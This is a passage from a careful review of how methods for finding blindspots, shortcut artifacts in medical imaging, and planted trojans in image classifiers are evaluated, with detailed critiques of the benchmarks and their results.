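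Spotlight beat Domino on the shapes but did far worse than Domino on COCO. Plumb and colleagues suspected that CLIP, which was trained on pictures from the web, represents photographs better than drawn shapes. To check, they ran Domino's clustering on the model's own representation instead of CLIP's. This raised Domino's discovery rate on the shapes from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's.

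This explains why Domino lagged behind on the shapes. Plumb and colleagues report the swap only for the shapes, so the swap doesn't establish why Domino did better on photographs. PlaneSpot also uses the model's own representation and had the highest discovery rate on COCO, so the representation alone can't explain Spotlight's 0.14. Spotlight's search method may also contribute.

### The models that Plumb and colleagues discarded

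The COCO scores leave out the 25 of 90 models that did not learn all their intended blindspots. Of the models with one planted blindspot, 26 of 30 were kept, but only 20 with two and 19 with three were. Models failed to learn narrow blindspots more often than broad ones, so the exclusions favour methods that are good at finding broad ones. Domino did better than PlaneSpot on models with a single broad blindspot, so the exclusions may have helped Domino.

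Discarding models also made the two trends hard to separate. A method might seem to perform well with three blindspots only because more of the blindspots in the remaining models were broad. Plumb and colleagues therefore ran separate tests, either varying the number of blindspots while keeping them all broad or planting a single blindspot and varying how narrow it was. Both trends held in these tests.

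The separate tests still have another bias, because they use only types of object that models had already learned as single blindspots. If a model struggles to learn a group as an exception, its representation probably doesn't separate that group well from similar images. That would also make the group hard to discover, so the published rates may be too high for blindspots of this kind. Including the models that failed to learn a planted blindspot would not remove the bias, since those models have no planted blindspot to find.

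A model may pass the check without having the intended blindspot. If a model fails only on zebras in tall grass, its average performance on all zebras also falls, so the experimenters may conclude that it learned the blindspot "zebras". A method that correctly reports zebras in tall grass could then lose points for covering too little of the supposed blindspot.

### Mislabelled groups and real artifacts

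Plumb and colleagues mislabelled every training image in a group because this was the most reliable technique they tried, but real blindspots rarely arise this way. When they instead flipped each label in the group with probability 0.5, models learned the intended blindspots in 36 of 50 configurations. Flipping labels with probability 0.3 worked in 5 of 50, and leaving the group out of the training data worked in none. They acknowledge that blindspots made by mislabelling may differ from natural ones.

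Mislabelled groups may be easier to find because a model has to distinguish a group from similar images to get the whole group wrong and the similar images right. Methods that use the model's representation can look for that distinction. A model that relies on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs doesn't need to distinguish collapsed lungs without drains as a group, and may represent them much like healthy lungs.

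In a partial test, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared three of the methods with its own, MCSD, on 886 settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark. For each cause of blindspot, the table shows the percentage of the ten top-ranked images in a reported group that belonged to the planted blindspot.

| Method | Correlation with another feature | Rare in training | Wrong labels |
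|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

All four methods were better at finding blindspots from wrong labels than blindspots from correlations, which are the closest to artifacts. This fits the concern about mislabelling, but the correlation settings use photographs of celebrities and the others use ImageNet, so the difference in images may explain some of the gap.

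PlaneSpot came last in this comparison after coming first in all three of its developers' tests. This is partly because the measure uses only ten images and ignores how much of the blindspot a method covers. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standardised evaluation and that studies often build their own datasets and make limited comparisons. In these papers, the developers' method usually ranks first, so the rankings are weak evidence about which method to use on a new model.

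*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tested Domino and Spotlight on models trained on data with known correlations, including a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On ordinary networks, an average of 53% of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching groups belonged to the known blindspots, compared with 5% for Spotlight. Spotlight did no better than a simple clustering method that ignores errors. It did much better on the benchmark's correlation settings, so it doesn't fail on every artifact.

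Konforti and colleagues' own method, CB-SLICE, works on models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then use those concepts to predict the label. It groups errors by which concepts the model got wrong. Its scores were considerably higher, at 0.78 or above on all four datasets, but it requires this kind of model and good concept labels.

Their results also show that a documented artifact can be a poor standard for judging these methods. The standard labels treat land birds on water as a blindspot, yet their model classified about 80% of these pictures correctly. In many of the failures, the model had misclassified the bird as medium-sized, which in this dataset usually means a water bird. A method that reported "land birds that look medium-sized, on lakes" would describe the failures more accurately than the standard labels do. When a group matched no known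 blindspot, Konforti and colleagues could assess it only by looking at the images.

### Asking people to describe the failures

For models whose blindspots are unknown, Plumb and colleagues proposed having people describe the suspected groups in words, then testing the model on new images that fit the descriptions. The new images are essential because blindspot methods select images the model gets wrong. If a model is right about 90% of images of zebras with people, but a method returns only the other 10%, a person will conclude that the model always fails on such images. Researchers can also use the written descriptions to compare blindspot methods with heatmaps or any other tool that helps people form a hypothesis.

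Plumb and colleagues tried something similar themselves on the tench, a fish in ImageNet. Earlier work had suggested that a model recognised tench by the hands holding them, which implies a blindspot for tench without people. Their plot suggested that the blindspot was tench under water. On pictures from a web search, the model recognised 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 under water. The earlier description was apparently too broad, though a difference of five pictures is weak evidence for the narrower one.

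In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran a study of this kind with 15 computer science students. They trained a model on COCO without planting any artifacts and showed the students groups of 20 images from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the model's errors. A student's description of a group counted as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.

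The students' descriptions were correct for 73% of the groups from Domino, 49% of those from PlaneSpot and 35% of the random samples. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant. The 35% is a baseline for how often people guess correctly from unsorted mistakes. The check may have favoured Domino slightly, since Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to look for matching photographs. They left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, and some of those descriptions may have been of real but rare failures.

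In this study, groups were not detectably more useful when a person could easily say what their images had in common, although many earlier evaluations had assumed they would be. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a group fitted the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two methods. The three students who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. A developer therefore needs to test a description on new images, however convincing the group looks.

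The photographs in this study showed familiar objects such as giraffes and broccoli, but with medical images it may take an expert even to recognise what a group has in common. When d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a model that classified faces by gender, they could recognise groups such as side views and young children, but they called their results on chest X-rays more ambiguous.

### Natural errors in faces and chest X-rays

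Yu and colleagues also compared the methods on models with no planted faults. One model recognised blond hair in CelebA, and another distinguished ill from healthy patients in CheXpert chest X-rays. The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on all images of a type and on the group each method reported.

| Images | All | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people | 76.4 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 68.4 | 33.8 |
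| Ill patients | 45.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 42.8 | 31.5 |
| Healthy patients | 91.0 | 64.9 | 88.4 | 69.5 | 63.3 |

Low accuracy on a group shows that a method found errors, but simply listing the model's mistakes would also do that. To measure whether the images in a group belong together, Yu and colleagues counted how many of them were among one another's nearest neighbours. MCSD scored highest on this measure for all three types of image, which is expected because it searches for groups with a high value.

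Every face in the sample of blond people from MCSD's group was a man's. Blond hair is much more common among women in CelebA, so MCSD recovered a natural correlation between hair color and gender without gender labels. Domino's group was also mostly men, but the pattern was harder to see.

For the chest X-rays, the images sampled from MCSD's group of ill patients were all frontal views, and those from its group of healthy patients were all taken from the left side. The model had classified many of these ill patients as healthy and many of these healthy patients as ill. It would be expected to make these errors if it had learned to associate side views with illness, which would be an artifact. Yu and colleagues don't test that explanation. A simple first check would be to compare the model's error rates on all frontal and all side views, separately for healthy and ill patients.

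## Planted and natural artifacts in medical datasets

A comparison of planted and natural artifacts works best when both are in the same data. Pahde and colleagues planted artifacts in four medical datasets, three of which already contained natural ones:

- ISIC2019 has 25,331 skin images showing eight types of lesion.
- HyperKvasir has 10,662 images from inside the digestive tract, which they sorted into diseased and not diseased.
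- From CheXpert they used 28,878 chest X-rays, on which the model has to recognise an enlarged heart.
- PTB-XL has 21,837 electrocardiograms, ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads.

The researchers trained two convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet50) and a Vision Transformer on the images, and a one-dimensional variant of ResNet50 on the electrocardiograms. Besides detecting artifacts, they used a framework called Reveal2Revise to correct the models and check the result.

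### From a few suspicious images to a corrected model

A person first uses SpRAy, DORA or a similar method to find a small set of images that contain, say, a ruler. The next steps are:

1. **Label the affected images.** The ruler images and a set of others yield a concept activation vector h for one layer of the model. Every image x then gets the score s = hᵀa(x), where a(x) is its activations in that layer. A person inspects the highest-scoring images that have no ruler label, corrects the labels and recomputes the vector. This repeats until the labels stop changing.
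2. **Locate the artifact.** If the activations are (2, 0, 5) and h is (0.5, −1, 0.8), the three neurons contribute 1, 0 and 4 to a score of 5. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces these contributions back to the pixels, and a threshold turns the resulting heatmap into a mask.
3. **Correct the model**, using the vector or the mask.
4. **Check the model again.** The main check compares accuracy on clean test images with accuracy on copies that all carry the artifact. Two others measure how much relevance falls on the artifact and how sensitive the output is to changes along the vector.

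Pahde and colleagues tested these steps separately. They computed the vectors from existing labels, not from a small cluster that a person had just found, and they did not report how many images someone would have to inspect to get good enough labels. The saving in labour is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### Ten artifacts in four datasets

Anders and colleagues had labelled the rulers and band-aids in the skin images, and Weng and colleagues the pacemakers in the X-rays. The table gives results for ResNet50 and a related one-dimensional network. The AUC and average precision measure how well the vector's score ranks images, at the layer with the highest average precision. The last column gives accuracy on test data that all carry the artifact, before and after correction with RR-ClArC, which penalises the model's sensitivity to the vector.

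| Artifact | Data | Origin | Labels from | AUC | Average precision | Accuracy before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | Skin | Planted in 20% of melanomas | Experimenters | 0.99 | 0.92 | 28 / 76 |
| Ruler | Skin | Natural | Anders and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Band-aid | Skin | Natural | Anders and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Skin marker | Skin | Natural | Not stated | – | – | Not tested |
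| Reflection | Skin | Natural | Not stated | – | – | Not tested |
| Timestamp | Digestive tract | Planted in 10% of diseased images | Experimenters | 1.00 | 0.96 | 62 / 96 |
| Insertion tube | Digestive tract | Natural | Not stated | – | – | Not tested |
| Extra brightness | Chest X-rays | Planted in 10% of enlarged hearts | Experimenters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 44 / 79 |
| Pacemaker | Chest X-rays | Natural | Weng and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.83 | Not tested |
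| Static noise | Electrocardiograms | Planted in 50% of cases of one condition | Experimenters | – | – | 94 / 96 |

The models learned the planted artifacts. When every skin image carried the black circle, ResNet50 classified 85% of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, up from 2%. The static noise filled the first second of one lead in half the recordings of patients with a thickened left heart chamber. Adding it to every recording raised the false alarm rate for that condition from 0% to 43%, but overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, presumably because it averages over 23 conditions. A developer who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the fault.

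Pahde and colleagues did not run this check on the natural artifacts. For example, they did not add rulers to skin images and count how many diagnoses changed. Clusters of relevance scores suggest that the models used rulers, band-aids and pacemakers, but the paper does not show how many diagnoses depended on them.

The ranking scores show no consistent gap between planted and natural artifacts. Band-aids were as easy to retrieve as extra brightness, and rulers as easy as the black circle. Pacemakers were harder, especially for the Vision Transformer, where the average precision was 0.47. The comparison is rough because average precision also depends on how common an artifact is. The scores also measure retrieval after someone has labelled examples, which is easier than discovering an artifact.

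The AUC alone would have hidden some failures. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, the vector for timestamps had an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of 0.43. With 50 stamped images among 1,000, an AUC of 0.98 means a stamped image ranks below 19 clean ones on average. A person going down the ranked list could therefore see many clean images among the first few dozen.

Neither kind of artifact was labelled perfectly. Among images labelled as free of rulers or pacemakers, the examples with very high scores did contain them, because earlier annotators had overlooked them. The published results for natural artifacts therefore count some correct detections as errors. Similarly, in the tests with planted artifacts, some supposedly clean images with high scores contained natural artifacts that resembled the planted ones.

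The evidence for discovery consists of plots and example images. Pahde and colleagues found all ten artifacts with at least one method, but they knew what to look for and report neither a discovery rate nor a false discovery rate. Different methods worked in different cases. Images with pacemakers formed a clear outlier cluster, while those with insertion tubes clustered together without standing out. Grouping predictions by the neurons they relied on revealed the tubes but did not clearly reveal the pacemakers.

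The same grouping method missed the planted timestamp in the Vision Transformer, although adding the timestamp to every image raised that model's false alarms for disease from 1% to 70%. A method can therefore miss a planted artifact even when the model relies on it strongly. The method did find a group of moles with reddened skin that nobody had planned to look for, but a dermatologist would need to judge whether the redness is an artifact.

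### Corrections that failed despite a good score

The correction worked well on the two convolutional networks but hardly at all on the Vision Transformer. Each cell gives accuracy (%) on test images that all carry the artifact, before and after RR-ClArC.

| Model | Black circle | Timestamp | Extra brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25 / 64 | 67 / 95 | 53 / 82 |
| ResNet50 | 28 / 76 | 62 / 96 | 44 / 79 |
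| Vision Transformer | 27 / 31 | 42 / 42 | 25 / 31 |

Yet the Vision Transformer's measured sensitivity to the vector fell to 0.00 for all three artifacts. The correction was perfect by that measure, but the model still gave wrong answers whenever an artifact appeared. The model may represent an artifact along several directions, so it can still use the others when one is blocked.

On the electrocardiograms, the sensitivity measure erred in the opposite direction. It rose slightly, from 0.06 to 0.10, even though P-ClArC, which removes the vector's direction from the activations, cut the false alarms from 43% to 2%. The test with added artifacts is more trustworthy in both cases because it measures the model's decisions directly.

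The P-ClArC results also show why the clean test set matters. On VGG16, P-ClArC raised accuracy on skin images with the black circle from 25% to 58%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%. The vector apparently overlapped with features the model needs for a legitimate diagnosis. A variant that edits the activations only when the vector indicates an artifact kept clean accuracy at 84% and was equally accurate on images with the circle.

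Another correction method, Right for the Right Reasons, penalises a model if small changes inside the artifact's mask would alter its output. It needs a mask for every affected image, and the automatic masks were sometimes poor. For the black circle, the overlap between the automatic mask and the true one was at most 16% of their combined area, because the heatmaps marked only the circle's edge. VGG16 still reached 73% accuracy after correction with either type of mask. This may be because the model recognised the circle by its edge, which the automatic masks covered. On ResNet50, the imprecision lowered accuracy from 51% with the true masks to 43% with the automatic ones.

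All of these correction scores are for planted artifacts. To get such scores for rulers, the experimenters would need to paste rulers convincingly onto thousands of skin images, or collect pictures of similar lesions with and without rulers.

### What experts and edited images can prove

Medical experts can establish that an artifact is present, but it can be hard to judge whether it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A dermatologist may draw on the skin because a lesion looks suspicious, and people receive pacemakers because they have heart disease. Pahde and colleagues count the ink and the pacemaker as artifacts because neither causes the condition, but both carry information about the patient. They report no trial in which doctors reviewed suspicious clusters without knowing the artifacts beforehand.

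To show that a model depends on the artifact, experimenters have to edit the input, as with the horse tag. If the artifact was planted, they can repeat the exact edit they made to the training data. A natural artifact usually has to be cut from one image and pasted into another, and the model may respond to pixels damaged by the edit instead of the artifact. A control edit of the same size can rule this out.

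Testing a model at another hospital requires no hypothesis about the artifact. If a correlation exists only at the first hospital, a model that relies on it should do worse elsewhere. But a lower score may have other causes, such as different patients or labels, and it doesn't show which feature the model relied on. Retraining can help identify the cause, because experimenters can change one property of the training data and compare the resulting models.

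### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

An early case involved all of these difficulties. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from each of the other two sources. The table shows the AUC for detecting pneumonia.

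| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Only the last gap between the two columns is statistically significant. The model trained on both sources seemed excellent until Zech and colleagues tested it on data from Indiana.

Much of the model's score could have come from recognising the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. If we pair a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would order 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so the rule ties them and they count half. The expected AUC is therefore about 0.86, and the rule reached 0.861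 on the test data without using any medical content.

The problem also showed up without a third hospital, when Zech and colleagues scored the combined model separately on each source. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the models trained on one source. Nearly all of the apparent benefit from combining the data disappeared when patients were compared only with others at the same hospital.

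The combined model still had the highest AUC in Indiana. A large drop in AUC at a new hospital shows that the internal score was misleading, but not that the model is worse than the alternatives. The ranking in Indiana is uncertain, though, because the X-rays there included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Networks correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. To test whether a pneumonia model would use information about the source hospital, Zech and colleagues retrained the network on groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only the share of cases from each hospital.

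When both hospitals had the same disease rate, the model did about equally well on new internal data and on data from Indiana. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, the model scored higher on the internal data but not on the Indiana data. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because it isolates the difference in disease rates as the cause. The hospitals' images differed naturally, but the experimenters controlled how those differences correlated with the disease. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully determine which image features the model used.

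### COVID-19 datasets from separate sources

The same problem was more extreme during the pandemic, when several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

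X-rays chosen for publication may show unusually clear signs of disease, which could explain the drop even if the model did not rely on artifacts. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. Simpler models had the same drop. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the other collection also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

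Heatmaps highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. This alone was weak evidence, because heatmaps readily mark conspicuous tags. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so the damage from cutting and pasting can't explain the result. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models used the patient's position.

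The external test missed part of the problem because a model can score well at another hospital by relying on an artifact that both hospitals share. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a model that relied on it could keep some of its advantage in Spain. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either may correlate with the disease in several places.

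DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. The share is uncertain because genuine signs may also be harder to recognise in images from unfamiliar equipment. The marker swaps are stronger evidence that the models relied on at least one artifact.

Researchers can also look for such artifacts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors for particular image properties, which the researchers certified and then applied to COVID-19 datasets. If a detector could separate positive from negative X-rays, that property was a possible shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can miss shortcuts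 based on properties the detectors don't cover, and finding a shortcut in a dataset does not show that a given model uses it.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason and adds that collecting more data does not necessarily help.

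### Concept dictionaries and two tests of unequal strength

A concept activation vector belongs to one layer of one model. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, instead describe the input itself as a combination of patterns from a fixed dictionary, which they can reuse for any model. For an input x and patterns d_j, their method, DictXAI, finds the coefficients α_j that minimise

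½‖x − Σ_j α_j d_j‖² + λ Σ_j |α_j|

The first term is small when the patterns reproduce the input closely, and the second sets most coefficients to zero. Any part of the input that the patterns do not reproduce is kept as a remainder, so the model's output does not change. DictXAI then assigns each pattern a share of that output. The simplest way is to subtract the pattern from the input and measure the change in output, f(x) − f(x − α_j d_j).

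The first test used 5,000 MNIST digits. Schnake and colleagues added a watermark (a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature) to every training image of a six. They ranked the 400 patterns in a learned dictionary by how strongly their heatmaps overlapped with the watermark, removed the top-ranked patterns from the images, and trained models on the cleaned data. They tested these models on data in which the watermark appeared equally often on all digits. At best, the models came within 0.7 percentage points of models trained on data without watermarks. Four of the five comparison methods did much worse.

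The researchers computed the overlap using an oracle mask that marks exactly where the watermark is, which is the information a detection method is supposed to find. The test shows that the dictionary can separate a known watermark from a digit with little damage to the digit, which is useful for cleaning data, but not that a person without the mask would pick out the right patterns or notice the watermark.

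Even the claim about cleaning is less certain than it looks from the scores. Schnake and colleagues tried many removal budgets and report the one with the highest test accuracy. A developer could not identify that budget without a test set free of the correlation. They also describe training new models from scratch in the main text but fine-tuning the old ones in the supplement. Only training from scratch would directly test their claim that cleaned data prevent new models from learning the shortcut.

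The second test used a model that classifies electrocardiograms by the width of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat. The model distinguished narrow complexes (85 milliseconds or less) from wide ones (105 or more) with 95% accuracy. The dictionary contained 300,000 waveforms of known position and width, so the explanation could refer to width directly. An ordinary heatmap marked the spikes but did not show how the model told the classes apart.

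The explanations, averaged over 200 recordings per class, suggested that the model looks mainly for wide complexes and outputs "narrow" when it finds none. If so, noise that obscures the signal should shift the output towards "narrow", even though noise doesn't change the heart. When Schnake and colleagues added moderate amounts of random noise to the recordings, the output did shift that way. In a clinic, a noisy recording could therefore make a patient with a dangerously wide complex appear normal.

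This supports a stronger claim than the watermark test, because nobody gave the method the answer. The explanation led to a prediction about the model's behaviour that could have failed, and the experimenters checked it with a measurement that uses neither the dictionary nor a mask.

The prediction was not very demanding, though, because the output could move in only two directions and a guess would have been right about half the time. Very strong noise also reversed the shift. The experiment covers only one model, and the fault it exposed is not an artifact in the usual sense, since the width of the complex is what the model should use. A closer test would plant noise in the recordings of one class, withhold its location, and check whether people who had only the explanations could predict the model's errors.

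## Planted trojans in image classifiers

Experimenters can use a trojan to test whether people learn about a fault from a method's output alone. Because the experimenters chose the trigger, they can tell whether a person's guess is right. They can also add the trigger to ordinary pictures and count how often the classifier's answer changes, as with the spurious score. For the benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in an image classifier, used nine methods to generate pictures of possible triggers, and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from those pictures.

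### Patches, styles and everyday objects

Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans, four of each type, in a ResNet50 that classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They did this by training the model a little further on data in which they had altered a small fraction of the pictures or labels. The last column gives the uptake check, which is how often the model gave the planted answer when the trigger was in the picture.

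| Type | What sets it off | Planted answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small image pasted anywhere in the picture | 92–98 |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole picture | 82–100 |
| Natural feature | An everyday object that is part of the scene | 31–43 |

Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so the trojans were hard to detect from the test score. Half of the patch and style trojans worked only in pictures of one class, such as wallets, to mimic real failures, which sometimes need a combination of features.

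For the natural features, Casper and colleagues changed only the labels. For instance, they found pictures that already contained a fork and relabelled some of them as cicadas. They consider this perhaps the most realistic type of trojan, since any model trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. These trojans were also much weaker than the others, meaning that the model depended on them least.

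### Generating a trigger from the model

An attribution map can reveal a trigger only to someone who has a picture containing it. Feature synthesis needs no such picture. It starts from a class and constructs an input that makes the model choose that class, much as DORA generates pictures for a neuron. To construct a patch p for class y, a method typically looks for the p that minimises

E[L(f(x ⊕ p), y)] + λR(p)

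where x ⊕ p is a random picture x with the patch pasted at a random place, f is the model, and L is the loss, which is low when the model answers y. E is the average over pictures and places. R penalises undesirable patches, such as very grainy ones, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the model has a trojan, a patch that resembles the trigger gives a low loss.

Many patches that look like noise to a person also give a low loss, and the methods differ mainly in how they avoid these. TABOR, which was designed to find trojans, penalises large alterations. Feature visualisation generates whole pictures that activate one output or hidden neuron. The Fourier version builds these pictures from waves, and the CPPN version uses a small pattern-drawing network. Robust feature-level adversaries are patches made by an image generator, so they tend to look like objects. One version adjusts the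 generator's internal activations, and another retrains the generator. SNAFUE searches a large collection of natural pictures for those that the classifier represents most like these patches.

### Who scored 49%

Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten with the lowest loss. Participants used these to choose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with averages by type calculated from the published scores for each trojan.

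| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, hidden neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, hidden neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
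| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The 49% that later work quotes as the record comes from the group that saw the results of all the methods together, as *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* also states. No single method reached 49%, although the best came within two points, a difference that is not statistically significant. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, a score of 49% means that about 42% recognised it.

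That average combines very different results. People who saw all the pictures identified 81% of the natural features but only 8% of the styles, which is below chance, so the pictures led people to choose wrong options. Adding more methods did not always help. Of the people who saw only TABOR's pictures, 45% identified one style trojan, compared with 7% of those who saw all nine sets.

Closely related methods could also produce very different results. For the fork trojan, the adjusted generator led 98% of people to the right answer and the retrained one led 1%. A developer who got such conflicting images for a real model wouldn't know which to trust.

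Participants chose from eight options that included the answer, and the methods had generated pictures for the trojan's target class. A developer examining an ordinary ImageNet model would have neither kind of help, and would have to go through up to 1,000 classes without knowing whether any of them had a fault.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, which would make the test much cheaper to run. CLIP's average confidence in the right option was at most 21% for any method, so they recommend using people for now.

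### Heatmaps against an edge detector

In a separate test, Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on two networks. The methods had an advantage because all 100 test pictures contained the trigger, a planted patch. Casper and colleagues measured the correlation between each attribution map and the true outline of the patch, and did the same with a simple edge detector for comparison.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. This agrees with the earlier finding that attribution maps can mislead users by highlighting whatever is conspicuous.

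The paper concludes that feature synthesis achieves more with less data. It does require less data, but the two tests used different measures, so their scores don't show which kind of method helps people more. Someone who sees the model classify a picture of a wallet with a sticker on it as an orangutan may suspect the sticker without a heatmap.

### Four triggers that nobody had disclosed

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that Yun's team set a new record on the 12 original trojans with an improved version of the retrained generator. The team's university, UNIST in South Korea, attributes the win partly to careful adjustment of the method's settings. The organisers had published all 12 triggers,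 so contestants could adjust their settings until the pictures resembled the triggers. The record may overstate how well the method would do on an unknown trigger.

A second challenge avoided this problem. The same network contained four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret, and contestants had one guess for each. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the results:

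| Entry | Correct guesses | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 of 4 | Retrained image generator |
| Nicolson | 4 of 4 | TextCAVs, which tests words instead of generating pictures |
| Moore and colleagues | 3 of 4 | Generated patch, then a caption and a cleaner redrawing |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 of 4 | Whole pictures optimised for variety |
| Nguyen | 1 of 4 | SNAFUE |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. There was no list of options to choose from, so luck can't account for many of the correct ones. The result is more impressive because the planted answers had appeared in only 18% to 40% of pictures with the trigger. Four of the five entries identified the weakest of the four trojans.

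The 75% is still not comparable with the 49%. The guesses came from specialists who could use any method, and all four secret trojans were of the type on which ordinary participants had already scored 81%. Contestants also knew that there were four trojans, that natural objects triggered them, and each one's target class, so they only had to identify the objects.

A potted plant made the network label images "punching bag", but the guess in the SNAFUE entry was boxing gloves. An ordinary model may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, so the method could have found something that the network really uses. The guess still had to be marked wrong, because the organisers had planted something else.

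Style trojans are difficult to find partly because a method that searches for whatever raises a class's score will find the class's ordinary features as well as the trigger. Tagade and Rumbelow reported that when they maximised the score directly, stronger natural features tended to hide the trojans. The captions that Moore and Shriver published from their entry recognisably described most of the patch and natural-feature trojans but none of the style trojans. For a style trojan whose target class was a breed of dog, the caption described a dog in the grass.

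### Comparing with a clean copy

The two entries that found all four secrets used methods that can separate the trigger from the ordinary features by comparing the trojaned network with a clean one. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes how Nicolson's method obtains a concept activation vector from a word. It trains a linear function h that converts CLIP's representation of a picture into the tested model's activations. Since CLIP represents words and pictures alike, h also turns a word c into a vector:

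v_c = h(Ψ(c))

where Ψ(c) is CLIP's representation of the word. The method then measures the model's sensitivity as TCAV does, but the user no longer has to collect example pictures.

For the competition, Nicolson had a language model list words related to each ImageNet class, then ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean ImageNet network was. Both networks should be about equally sensitive to words for ordinary features, so those words should rank low. Yun and colleagues also used differences between the trojaned and clean networks' predictions.

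This comparison is a good way to find a trojan that someone has added to a known model, but it would be much less useful for a natural artifact. If ImageNet's pictures of garbage trucks carry a watermark, every network trained on them may learn it, and the comparison would remove it along with expected features such as wheels. A developer would need a second model trained on data without the artifact, which is difficult to arrange before anyone knows what the artifact is. TextCAVs doesn't strictly need a clean network, because a person can discard the expected words, but the results then depend on that person's judgement again.

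### A basic sanity check

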